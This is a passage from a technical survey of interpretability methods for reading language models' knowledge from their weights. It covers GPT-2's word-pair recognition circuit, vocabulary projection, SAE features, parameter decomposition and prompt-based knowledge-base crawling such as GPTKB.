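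Two of the six terms depend only on position, and they determine where a head attends when content makes no difference. The term $b^\top p_j/\sigma_j$ rises steadily along the text, which favours recent tokens. The term that compares two positions rises and falls in waves, but is also high near the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two and applied the softmax, the waves almost vanished and most of the attention fell on the nearest tokens. They then measured attention at position 500 in real text. Head 7 matched the prediction, but head 1 attended mainly to the current token, because its affinity matrix has very high scores for tokens paired with themselves.

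*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) calls the purely positional part of a head's attention its *positional kernel*. The exponential of each score is approximately a position factor $\pi_j$ multiplied by a content factor $f_j$. The kernel $k_j$ and the head's attention $A_j$ are then

$$k_j = \frac{\pi_j}{\sum_m \pi_m}, \qquad A_j = \frac{k_j f_j}{\sum_m k_m f_m} .$$

The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if all the content factors were equal. It depends only weakly on the current token and tends to keep its shape as the current position moves along the text. In GPT-2 small's first layer, some kernels concentrate on nearby tokens, some decay slowly over a longer stretch, and some are nearly uniform.

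*Localising recognition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the heads by which tokens their output depends on. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels. Heads 1 and 5 are *duplicate token heads*, which attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. The other heads depend mainly on distant tokens. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* counts three duplicate token heads and adds that head 1 prefers nearby copies. The table combines the grouping from *Localising recognition* with the affinity results.

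| What the head mainly attends to | Heads | Average AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The last few tokens | 7, 4, 3 | 0.88, 0.69, 0.63 |
| Copies of the current token | 1, 5 | 0.40, 0.29 |
| Distant tokens | 11, 6, 0, 10, 2, 8, 9 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.73, 0.62, 0.55, 0.44, 0.40 |

Heads 11, 6 and 0 separate real pairs better than heads 4 and 3 do, although they do not concentrate on neighbouring tokens, possibly because tokens that form common pairs also tend to appear in the same texts. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to identify a head that detects word pairs. Head 7 stands out because it has both the best separation and a local kernel.

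The term $b^\top e_j/\sigma_j$ also has a large effect on how much attention a token attracts, whatever the current token is. In head 7, the term is higher for rarer tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68), which probably helps the head attend to " Hong" rather than " the" or " of".

### One neuron from ten phrases

Ranking pairs by affinity score alone mixes real pairs with nonsense. To improve the ranking, *Localising recognition* looks for a neuron that uses head 7's output to separate known pairs from unknown ones. The idea came from SAE studies such as the one by Ferrando and colleagues, which found features for known entities, but the search does not use an SAE. It uses five known phrases (" George Bush", " hot dog", " Social Security", " real estate" and " Air Force") and five unknown ones (" Shark car", " Hot cat", " Arctic vine", " Time swing" and " Bottle Loop").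 Three of each were used to find candidate neurons, and the other two to check them.

In a search of the first layer, only neuron 2946 had an activation above 0 on every known phrase and below 0.05 on every unknown one. Its usual label is 0.2946, where the 0 stands for the first layer.

Ten phrases are very few for a search through 3,072 neurons. A neuron active on a random half of all phrases would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten tests, so about three neurons would pass by chance in a layer of such neurons. Neurons that are active less often would pass by chance more rarely. *Localising recognition* acknowledges that the set is tiny and relies on a later check. If the neuron does respond to familiar pairs, the circuit behind it should lead to other familiar pairs that were not among the ten.

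An earlier version of the work describes neuron 0.2946 as one of several that respond to known names. Its activation is typically about 2.0 on known pairs and close to zero on unknown ones, though it misses some familiar names. The author recalled choosing it using fewer than five examples, then checking it on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the text on which a neuron is most active. Those passages suggested that the neuron responds somewhat more to American topics. A corpus therefore played a small part in confirming the choice of neuron, but it did not supply the candidate pairs.

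### Three checks on each pair

*Localising recognition* then splits the neuron's input into contributions from each head. Heads 1 and 5 mostly pass on information about the current token, so the paper groups them with the *direct path*, which carries the token's own embedding to the MLP through the residual stream. It ignores the heads that depend on distant tokens because they could not distinguish one local pair from another. Of the three heads with local kernels, head 7 matters most, because it adds a large positive amount to the neuron's input on known pairs and a large negative amount on unknown ones.

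The reason is a difference in where head 7 attends. At the end of a known pair, it gives almost all its attention to the previous token. At the end of an unknown pair, it spreads its attention over about five tokens. The part of the neuron's input that separates the two cases is approximately

$$z_i \approx s(x_i) + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, c(x_j),$$

where $x_i$ now stands for the token at position $i$. The direct path contributes $s(x_i)$, and $c(x_j)$ is the amount that head 7 would add if it gave all its attention to token $x_j$. Tokens that often begin a known pair have a high $c$, while filler words and other tokens that rarely begin one have a negative $c$.

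Suppose $c$ is 2 for " Hong" and −0.5 for each of the other nearby tokens. At " Kong", if head 7 gives 90% of its attention to " Hong", it adds $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.75$ to the neuron's input. At " table" in " Hong table", if the head gives 20% to each of five tokens, including " Hong", it adds $0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0$. The neuron gets a different input in each case, even though the previous token is " Hong" in both.

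In effect, the direct path checks that the current token often ends a known pair, head 7's attention pattern checks that the previous token matches it, and the value of $c$ checks that the previous token often begins a known pair. According to *Localising recognition*, a text made entirely of tokens that begin known pairs should cause false positives in the neuron, because head 7 would add a positive amount wherever it attended. Ordinary text has enough filler tokens to prevent this.

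### From 2.5 billion pairs to a list

The earlier version of the work turned these checks into a two-step filter. For each current token $b$, the first step kept the tokens $a$ whose score in head 7's affinity matrix was at least about 4.0 above average and higher than $b$'s score with itself, so that the head would not simply attend to the current token. About one million of the 2.5 billion pairs passed this step, or one in 2,500, but many of them were still nonsense.

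The second step assumed that head 7 gives all its attention to $a$, which reduces the neuron's input to $s(b) + c(a)$. The filter kept pairs whose sum was above a threshold. Precise values matter less if known and unknown pairs are far apart, and the author expected a sharp boundary based on SAE results.

The author chose a threshold that would make the list short enough to print and kept only pairs in which both tokens begin with a space, because these tend to be names. This left 192 pairs, including " Hong Kong", " Super Bowl", " Cold War", " Planned Parenthood", " ice cream", " San Diego" and " San Antonio".

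Some of the other entries are pieces of longer names. " Joe Rog" and " Philadelphia Inqu" stop partway through a word because the tokenizer splits "Rogan" and "Inquirer" and the filter considers only two tokens. " Call Duty", " Ghost Shell" and " Major Soccer" leave out the middle of "Call of Duty", "Ghost in the Shell" and "Major League Soccer". Head 7 can attend to any of the last few tokens, so affinities between words that are close but not adjacent can be useful. The affinity matrix has no information about distance, so the filter reports these pairs as if the words were adjacent.

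Other entries are wrong, such as " Marshall Kong", " Serge sheets" and " Capitol dioxide". The author wrote that it "feels like at least 50%" of the pairs are real, which was an impression of the output rather than the result of grading it. There was no written rule for what counts as real, and the figure could change considerably depending on whether entries like " Joe Rog" and " Call Duty" are included.

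*Localising recognition* changes the first step of the filter. It places each pair after a fixed, generic stretch of text and keeps the pair if the previous token would get at least a set share of head 7's attention. It can check this from the affinity scores, without computing the attention. The second step again adds the two contributions to the neuron and applies a threshold. A few known pairs are used to set both thresholds. The printed sample has 260 pairs, including " Industrial Revolution", " Tom Brady", " glass ceiling" and " steering wheel", but also " Samsung Davis", " electrical flowers" and " Keith Average".

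Only four pairs appear in both printed samples: " Super Bowl", " Final Fantasy", " NC affiliate" and the little-known " Mountain Caller". Both samples are small and depend on thresholds that the author chose for display, so neither is a complete list of what the filter accepts. The newer filter runs in under a second on one graphics card, but *Localising recognition* says that its main purpose is to validate the circuit by finding new known pairs, "rather than beating baselines".

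### Where the false pairs come from

The second step of the filter doesn't measure whether two tokens belong together, because it only adds one number for $a$ to another for $b$. Any strong first token can therefore pass with any strong second token. " Marshall" and " Kong" may each be plausible parts of a name, and only head 7's affinity score could have excluded the pair.

That score is imprecise because head 7 uses only 64 dimensions. Its $W_{QK}$ is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix. Each token therefore has a query of 64 numbers, used when it is the current token, and a key of 64 numbers, used when it is an earlier token. Apart from rescaling, the affinity of a pair is the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. The affinity matrix therefore has a rank of at most 64, and about 6.4 million numbers determine its 2.5 billion scores.

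As a result, the head cannot set each pair's score separately. If training moves the query of " Kong" towards the key of " Hong", " Kong" also scores higher with every other token whose key points in a similar direction. " Marshall" may be one of these tokens. " Serge" begins nine of the 192 pairs in the earlier list, including " Serge Johnson", " Serge balls" and " Serge sheets", possibly because its key happens to match many different queries.

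Training does little to correct such matches, because it adjusts the weights only in response to sequences in the training text, which include a small fraction of all possible pairs. If " Marshall Kong" never occurs there, recognising it by mistake does not increase the training loss. *Localising recognition* therefore predicts that a search through all pairs will find "glitch" entities, which are unfamiliar pairs that the circuit accepts.

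People's names are a common source of false pairs. In the earlier version, a famous surname often appeared with about five different first names, probably because common first names occur in many known names and so have a high $c$. The method then relies on head 7 to detect whether the first name goes with the surname, and head 7 often fails to distinguish one first name from another. For example, " Billy Graham" and " Anton Graham" are both on the earlier list.

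GPT-2 as a whole may not treat these false pairs as known, since later layers could correct the first layer's errors. The earlier version raised this possibility but did not test it. *Localising recognition* suggests that even a rough detector would be useful. GPT-2 has to represent many more pairs than its residual stream has dimensions, so the representations overlap, and an unknown pair can partly resemble several known ones. The model could ignore these resemblances when the recognition neuron is inactive. This explanation is a hypothesis, and it would work less well for unknown pairs that do activate the neuron.

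### Predicting a pair and recognising it

The first layer also helps GPT-2 predict the next token, and researchers use "bigram" for this kind of prediction too. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the part of a model that predicts the next token from the current token alone, such as " Kong" after " Hong". They froze the model's weights and learned a mask that sets most of them to zero. They trained the mask to match bigram probabilities on English web text, with a penalty for keeping more weights. They left the embeddings and LayerNorm weights unmasked.

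Chang and Bergen found that about 10 million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions in every model they tested, up to about 1 billion parameters. They compared each token's surprisal (its negative log probability) under the subnetwork and under a simple bigram model. For GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.979, compared with 0.624 for the full model, which also uses earlier context. In the largest Pythia model they tested, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached 0.959.

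The masking method can find fairly good subnetworks even in models with random weights, particularly if those models have trained embeddings. A high correlation alone therefore does not prove that the full model uses the subnetwork. Removing the subnetwork gives better evidence, and Chang and Bergen found that doing so drastically worsened the trained models' predictions.

More of the subnetwork's weights were in the first MLP layer than in any other part of the model. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, only 6.3% of them were in the query and key matrices. This makes sense because predicting from the current token does not require looking back at earlier tokens. Recognizing a pair does, and head 7's affinity matrix is computed from the query and key weights. A researcher could list likely pairs by running the subnetwork on every token in the vocabulary, but the list would have the same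 weakness with pairs such as " San Antonio" as any list based on probability.

### Applying the filter to newer models

Both printed lists come from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. A newer model would need a different calculation, because the six-term split depends on features of GPT-2 that later models lack. Kamoda and colleagues point out that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms in these calculations, which removes the last two terms of the split. Many newer models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. Each attention score then depends on the two tokens and the distance between them.

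In principle, one could still run a similar search by fixing the distance at one token and computing a first-layer affinity matrix for adjacent pairs. With Llama-3-8b's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the matrix would have about 16 billion entries per head.

A larger obstacle is that newer models may not join tokens in the first layer. The merge that Busigin and Pinter traced in Llama-2-7b relies on attention in the second layer. When they copied the state at the last token between runs, two-token words reached a set level of recovery after the third layer, while three-token words that differ in their first token needed six layers. Words need more layers when the token that distinguishes them is further from the end. Beyond the first layer, a table of token embeddings doesn't give the exact input to each head, so a filter for such a model would first have to approximate what the earlier layers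 add.

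## Reading knowledge from weights in the rest of the model

The filter for GPT-2's word pairs works because researchers know in advance what inputs the first layer can receive. They do not know this for deeper layers, but the outputs of those layers are easier to interpret. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, which the unembedding matrix converts into token scores at the end. A researcher can therefore multiply any vector that a component adds by that matrix to see which tokens the vector makes more likely.

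This calculation covers every component in the model, including those a given corpus would rarely activate. It also gives different information from a list of top-activating passages. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such passages show when a feature is active, but not how the model's computation would change without it.

### Turning a weight vector into a list of tokens

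Leaving aside biases, an MLP layer with input $x$ computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i ,$$

where $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ compares with the stream, $f$ is the activation function, and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, the neuron's direct contribution to that token's score (ignoring the final normalisation) is

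$$f(k_i \cdot x)\,(v_i \cdot u_t).$$

The first factor depends on the text, and the second depends only on the weights. Sorting the vocabulary by $v_i \cdot u_t$ gives the tokens that the neuron promotes. If the top entries were " goal", " striker" and " penalty", the neuron would push the model towards football words whenever it was active. The list would not show which inputs activate the neuron, or any effect it has through later layers, which read the same stream before the unembedding does.

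Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) introduced this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They described each $k_i$ as a key that matches certain inputs and each $v_i$ as the value stored under it. They projected the values onto the vocabulary, but interpreted the keys by searching the training text for the passages that activated each one. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2023) extended the projection to all of a transformer's parameters, including those of the attention heads.

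For an attention head, the projection gives a table of token pairs. A head that attends to a token copies information about it through $W_{OV}$, so the product

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

has one entry for each source token and each token that the head might promote in response. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used this table to work out what heads do. If a head maps countries to their capitals, " Paris" should be among the highest entries for " France". They took pairs that illustrate a relation and calculated how often the right answer ranked near the top. They tested 20 such operations in six models and found that the scores correlated with what the heads produced in real forward passes.

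This comes close to a list of facts. A researcher who found a head with a high score for capitals could print its top entry for every country. However, the table also has a top entry for tokens such as " table" and " quickly", so the researcher would need another way to determine which rows contain facts. Because the table uses single-token embeddings, it also has no row for a country whose name takes several tokens.

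### Searching the weights for a topic

A researcher can also run the projection in the other direction, starting with a subject and looking for the weights related to it. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* They reasoned that if weight vectors correspond to tokens, they should be searchable by similarity, as when a search engine compares a query with documents. They represented a topic as a vector in the embedding space and looked for the closest weight vectors. "Statically" means that the search uses no forward or backward passes.

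They tested this assumption on a range of financial concepts in several models, and on toxic language. They concluded that the approach has promise and limitations.

Even a successful search of this kind would not list everything the model knows. The researcher has to name the topic, which brings back the availability bias that Hu and colleagues found in benchmarks. A weight vector close to " bond" and " yield" also shows only that some component deals with those words, not which statements about bonds the model would get right.

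### Reading SAE features instead of neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the tokens they promote can be hard to interpret. Liu and Deng note that an earlier attempt to explain ordinary neurons by their predicted tokens generally did worse than its baseline. They applied the same idea to SAE features, which are meant to represent one property each, using existing SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

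An SAE has two sets of weights for each feature. The encoder direction $r_j$ determines when feature $j$ is active, and the decoder direction $d_j$ is what the feature adds to the reconstructed stream. Liu and Deng compared the first with every token's embedding $e_t$ and the second with every token's unembedding vector $u_t$:

$$\text{input score} = r_j \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{output score} = \operatorname{Norm}(d_j) \cdot u_t .$$

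Here Norm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely.

To decide automatically whether a feature's tokens belong together, Liu and Deng compared 23 measures and chose three:

- *Levenshtein similarity* measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one token into another and divides by the length of the longer one. "http" and "https" differ by one change in five characters, so their similarity is 0.8.
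- *Cosine similarity* measures how close the embeddings of the top ten tokens are to each other.
- *Top-100 entropy* measures how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens. It is low when a few tokens stand out.

A feature counts as *semantic* if it passes a threshold on all three. In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one such feature promotes " freezer", " refrigeration" and " ice", and another promotes "your" in several languages. A third promotes "Ex", "ex", "exh" and "EXC", which share letters but not a meaning. The spelling criterion favours groups like this one. A feature that promoted the surnames of famous physicists would be more useful in a list of what the model knows, but it would probably fail the spelling criterion because the names have little spelling in common.

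### How many features pass

Averaged over all layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B met the three criteria on the output side. These figures depend heavily on the thresholds. The measures vary continuously, with no obvious gap between coherent and incoherent features, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Half of that layer's features therefore pass each criterion. At most half can pass all three, and one in eight would if the criteria were independent.

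Liu and Deng also report results for other thresholds. With cut-offs at the 25th percentile, 50.5% of Gemma-2-9B's features pass, and at the 75th percentile, 10.0% do. The figure of about a quarter therefore results from using the median as the cut-off, and doesn't measure the share of features that have a meaning.

The pattern across layers is much more stable. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. On the output side, moving the thresholds between the 25th and 75th percentiles hardly changed the ranking of layers by pass rate (the rank correlation with the original was at least 0.95 in all three models).

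Llama-3.1-8B shows a different pattern because its embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, whereas Gemma 2 uses one matrix for both. In Llama, the output-side pass rate is close to zero in the early layers and rises to over 50% in the last. The input-side rate is high at first and negligible after the first third of the model. Early features respond to incoming tokens and late features predict outgoing ones, so searching Llama's early layers with only the unembedding would find almost nothing. Few features in the middle layers have a clear list of tokens on either side.

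### Two checks on the labels

To test the labels, Liu and Deng had another model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge the token lists. For each model and type of score, they took 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three from each of eight layers. They gave Llama each feature's top five tokens, without the label, and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its agreement with the labels averaged 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

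This result covers the easiest cases, since it excludes features that passed only one or two criteria. The judge also saw the same token lists that the criteria had scored. Its answers are evidence that the criteria find coherent lists, but they cannot show that a feature responds to the subject its tokens suggest.

In the second check, Liu and Deng removed features from a running model. For each of 100 semantic features per layer, they took the text that activates the feature most strongly and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks. They then subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured how much the score of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed another feature from the same layer. This feature failed all three criteria but was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

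Across 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The experiment always measured the semantic feature's own top token, which the comparison feature had no reason to affect. It also used text chosen to activate the semantic feature as strongly as possible. Matching the lengths of the decoder directions does not correct for this, because a feature's contribution also depends on how active it is. The change in the whole next-token distribution is better evidence because it does not favour any one token. That change was also far larger for semantic features, although the difference in activity could account for some of it.

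The test supports only the output scores, because removing a feature shows what it does once active but not which tokens activate it. Although the labels come from the weights, testing whether they describe the model's behaviour meant running the model on text, since the researchers needed a passage on which each feature was active.

### Features that direct attention

A feature without a clear list of tokens may still have a definite function. Liu and Deng studied how features affect attention in the next layer. For each head, they multiplied one feature's decoder direction by the query weights and another's by the key weights, then took the dot product of the two results. The token affinity matrix uses the same calculation, with tokens instead of features.

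They called a feature a *query specialist* if it would direct more than 95% of its attention to ten features in at least one head. By this definition, 53.8% of Gemma-2-9B's features were query specialists, compared with 9.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The percentages again depend on the threshold, but removing query specialists changed the predicted head's attention far more than removing comparison features did.

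This suggests a way to search for word combinations beyond the first layer. With Gemma-2-9B's 16,384 features per layer, a table of feature pairs has about 268 million entries per head, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-2's table of token pairs. A high score would mean that a position with one feature attends to an earlier position with the other. Liu and Deng did not use the table to list names. Its drawback for that purpose is that each feature competes for attention with every other feature in the SAE, while only a few hundred might be active in a real text.

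Liu and Deng's method also depends on text, because its SAE is trained on text. If a name was rare in the training corpus, the SAE may have no feature for it, in which case analyzing the SAE's weights will not reveal the name.

The SAE may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a computation need not involve more neurons than features. They used this result to trace circuits through neurons directly. But even a small number of neurons can be hard to interpret, so projecting each one onto the vocabulary might not give a coherent list.

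### Finding tokens that a model never learned

Weights can also show what a model has failed to learn. Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so the vocabulary can include tokens that the model almost never saw. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such tokens in a prompt can cause strange output.

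In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the embedding and unembedding matrices for tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. Training lowers the scores of all tokens that do not come next in the text. A token that never comes next receives only this kind of adjustment, so the unembedding vectors of unused tokens end up close together. Land and Bartolo took a few tokens they knew were unused and measured how close every other token's unembedding vector was to theirs. For models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, they could also use the length of the input embedding, which tends to be unusual for tokens that rarely appeared in training.

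They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt. They found such tokens in a wide range of models.

Land and Bartolo use the weights to find candidate tokens, then test the model's behaviour to decide which ones to keep. The two printed lists of GPT-2 word pairs were made without such a test. The test is easy for tokens because a model should be able to repeat any token it has learned. There is no equally simple test of whether a model treats a pair such as " ice cream" as a unit, because it can repeat two familiar words either way.

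### Why complete facts are harder to read

A fact such as the sport that Michael Jordan played is a larger piece of knowledge than a pair of words. In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a model looks up such facts and published the results in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They chose the narrowest task they could, recalling whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They studied Pythia 2.8B on 1,500 athletes, with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

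They found the circuit. For a name of two tokens, attention in the first two layers brings the first name's embedding to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then process the combination, after which a linear classifier can read the sport from the residual stream. Heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt. The team could remove most of the other early components with little loss, which left a five-layer network that gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

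They failed to explain how those five layers turn a name into a sport. One hypothesis was that the first few layers *hash* each name, giving it an almost arbitrary vector unlike any other name's, and that later layers look up the sport for each hash. If so, the classifier should not be able to read the sport in the layers that do the hashing, but its accuracy improved steadily through those layers. The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis but thought it might be partly true.

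The researchers attribute the failure to memorisation. When a model applies a rule, it produces intermediate results that a researcher can look for. But learning that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model learn that George Brett plays baseball, so it has to store each association separately, and nothing in training favours storing them in a form that people can read. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team had all the data.

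Projection onto the vocabulary works particularly poorly for facts of this kind. It may show that a neuron promotes " basketball", but a list needs the names that activate the neuron. Those names depend on the neuron's input weights and on everything the earlier layers have added, and many names share the same neurons. The recognition filter in GPT-2's first layer avoids this problem because it only detects whether a pair is familiar, and a single neuron provides a usable signal for that.

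The team recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the representations that come out. One can always compute such a table by feeding in names and recording the sport for each, even without understanding the mechanism. Enumerating facts this way, however, requires somebody to supply the names. They could come from a corpus, or perhaps from a filter that lists familiar pairs, but not from the part of the model that stores the sports. The team also noted that without understanding the mechanism, it is hard to verify that one has found every fact in those layers.

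These results cover one type of fact in one model. The five layers have about 10,000 neurons each, so 1,500 athletes may have been too few to determine what each neuron does. The team acknowledged this, and their conclusion that there is little more structure to find was only their best guess. They had spent six to seven months of full-time work on the project.

### Splitting the weights into parts

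Neurons and heads may simply be the wrong units for reading facts. *Parameter decomposition* looks for better ones by splitting the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c w_c\, r_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction $r_c$ from its input and writes one direction $w_c$. There are many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. It trains the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, and it tests whether a subcomponent is needed by partly removing it and checking whether the model's output changes.

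An early version of parameter decomposition needed too much compute to use on anything but very small networks, and it was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a version that needs less compute and removes unneeded subcomponents by random amounts. They showed that it finds the known mechanisms in toy models.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied this method to facts about athletes. They decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Together, the two sentences required 96 subcomponents. Three of these, all in the first MLP layer, were each active on only one of the names. Two were active on parts of "Kobe Bryant" and one on "Woods".

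Removing the matching directions from the original model sharply reduced the probability of the right sport and had little effect on the other athlete. For Kobe Bryant, the drop was largest when Christensen and Smith removed one direction for the first name and one for the surname. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. A simpler explanation that also fits their result is that the directions help the model recognise the name. Removing them would then make every later step fail, wherever the sport is stored. The reversed question does not rule this out, because the name is the answer there and does not appear in the prompt. They describe their evaluation as qualitative, and their method began with two facts they already knew the model had. Like the circuits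 that Yao and colleagues built, the method therefore traces known facts and does not list new ones.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) went on to decompose a whole language model, a four-layer network with 67 million parameters trained on the Pile. Their main change was to make the removal test search for the combination of removals that damages the output most, rather than remove random amounts of the unneeded subcomponents. They train the decomposition to withstand this damage, which makes it harder for a subcomponent to look unnecessary when the model relies on it. According to Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, about 10,000 subcomponents were enough for all 24 of the model's weight matrices, and many are active in coherent contexts.

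Some of these subcomponents work in pairs, like the query and key weights of GPT-2's head 7. In one attention layer, a query subcomponent that responds to certain forms of "to be" works with a key subcomponent to detect the word "it" with such a verb. Subcomponents in attention layers typically span several heads, so searching one head at a time could miss part of such a pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the link between weights and vocabulary to edit the model. They took a subcomponent that responds to the first characters of emoticons and pointed its output direction towards the unembedding vector for "o", after which the model predicted surprised faces. For that subcomponent, at least, the tokens its output weights promote are a good guide to its effect.

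The method still relies on text to learn which subcomponents matter for each input, and researchers still interpret a subcomponent largely by reading the passages on which it is active. The paper's main worked examples are about grammar and punctuation, such as choosing "his" or "her" and closing brackets. These follow rules, which the *Fact Finding* team expected to be readable. Decomposing a model that can name the sports of thousands of athletes, and recovering those sports from the subcomponents, would be a stronger reply to *Fact Finding*.

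Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, report that between 12% and 31% of the weights in such a model have a single short description that identifies what they are for. Most of the weights still lack one. The approach also requires training a new model, so it cannot list what an existing model knows.

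## The case for asking the model itself

The *Fact Finding* team spent months on the weights of one small model without learning how they encode an athlete's sport. Anyone with access to a chat model can ask it which sport an athlete plays. A program that asks enough questions and follows up on the answers can produce a list of what the model knows without searching a corpus or reading the weights. Those two approaches are therefore worth the extra work only if they find something that questions do not.

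The questions have to be specific, because a model has no overview of its own knowledge. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* gives the example of asking ChatGPT how many people it knows. ChatGPT replied that it doesn't "know" any, and it also claimed to know more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones. But a collection of facts that researchers drew from GPT-4.1, one subject at a time, contained 1.2 million people and more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones.

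### Completing facts in a database

In early work, researchers gave the model part of a fact and asked it for the rest. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a test in which BERT, an early Google language model, fills the blank in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___". *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT got about 32% of the facts right and that later prompts raised this to almost 50%. Most tests of this kind accepted only single-token answers, which ruled out many names.

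Alivanistos and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, four worked examples followed by a subject and a relation, such as Niger and the countries it borders. GPT-3 could give any number of answers, including none. For some relations, they then turned each answer into a statement ("Niger neighbours Libya") and asked GPT-3 whether it was true. About 61% of the answers this check removed were wrong, and the rest were correct. Writing the question as a bare subject and relation instead of an English sentence raised average precision from 0.66 to 0.71 and left recall unchanged.

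In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to fill gaps in Wikidata. They kept an answer only if GPT-3 gave its first token a high enough probability. From human checks of 800 answers, they estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million statements at 90% precision. However, about 96% of those statements concern three relations: the language of a written work, the languages a person speaks, and a person's native language. They point out that names often reveal nationality, and they suspect that GPT-3 often predicts a native language from the name alone. An answer can therefore be right even if the person never appeared in the model's training text.

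All these methods need somebody to supply the subjects and relations. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built LMCRAWL, which needs only a starting entity. It prompts the model for the relations that apply to the entity, then for the objects of each relation. According to the audit, it typically produces fewer than 100 facts per starting entity after two rounds.

### How GPTKB questions a model

Hu and colleagues extended this idea to millions of subjects. They used GPT-4o-mini to build a knowledge base called GPTKB and replaced LMCRAWL's separate questions about relations with one prompt per subject.

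The process starts with a single *seed entity*, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who described an early form of hypertext. Hu and colleagues prompt the model for facts about him as *triples*, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). At least one triple must state what kind of thing the subject is. They found that models returned similar numbers of triples for famous and obscure subjects, so they added guidance that linked the expected number to the subject's popularity.

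The next step is to find new names among the objects that the model can answer questions about, such as "MIT", and leave out other objects, such as dates. In early attempts, the program followed up on too many kinds of object and drifted into translations and general vocabulary. Standard software for detecting names did poorly on short labels without a surrounding sentence, so Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the objects itself.

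Each new name becomes the subject of another prompt. The crawl reaches MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues argue that the choice of seed hardly matters because well-known entities are densely connected. They asked about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them before stopping after ten layers. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* later showed that smaller crawls on a single topic can end on their own, though not with every model.

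### Merging duplicates

Because GPT-4o-mini answers each prompt separately, it uses different words for the same relation. The crawl produced 788,000 distinct predicates, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". To merge them, Hu and colleagues sorted the predicates by frequency and compared each with all the more frequent ones, using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. A predicate $r$ joins its closest match if the similarity exceeds

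$$\tau(r) = \operatorname{clip}\left(1.4\,\frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}},\; 0.75,\; 0.95\right),$$

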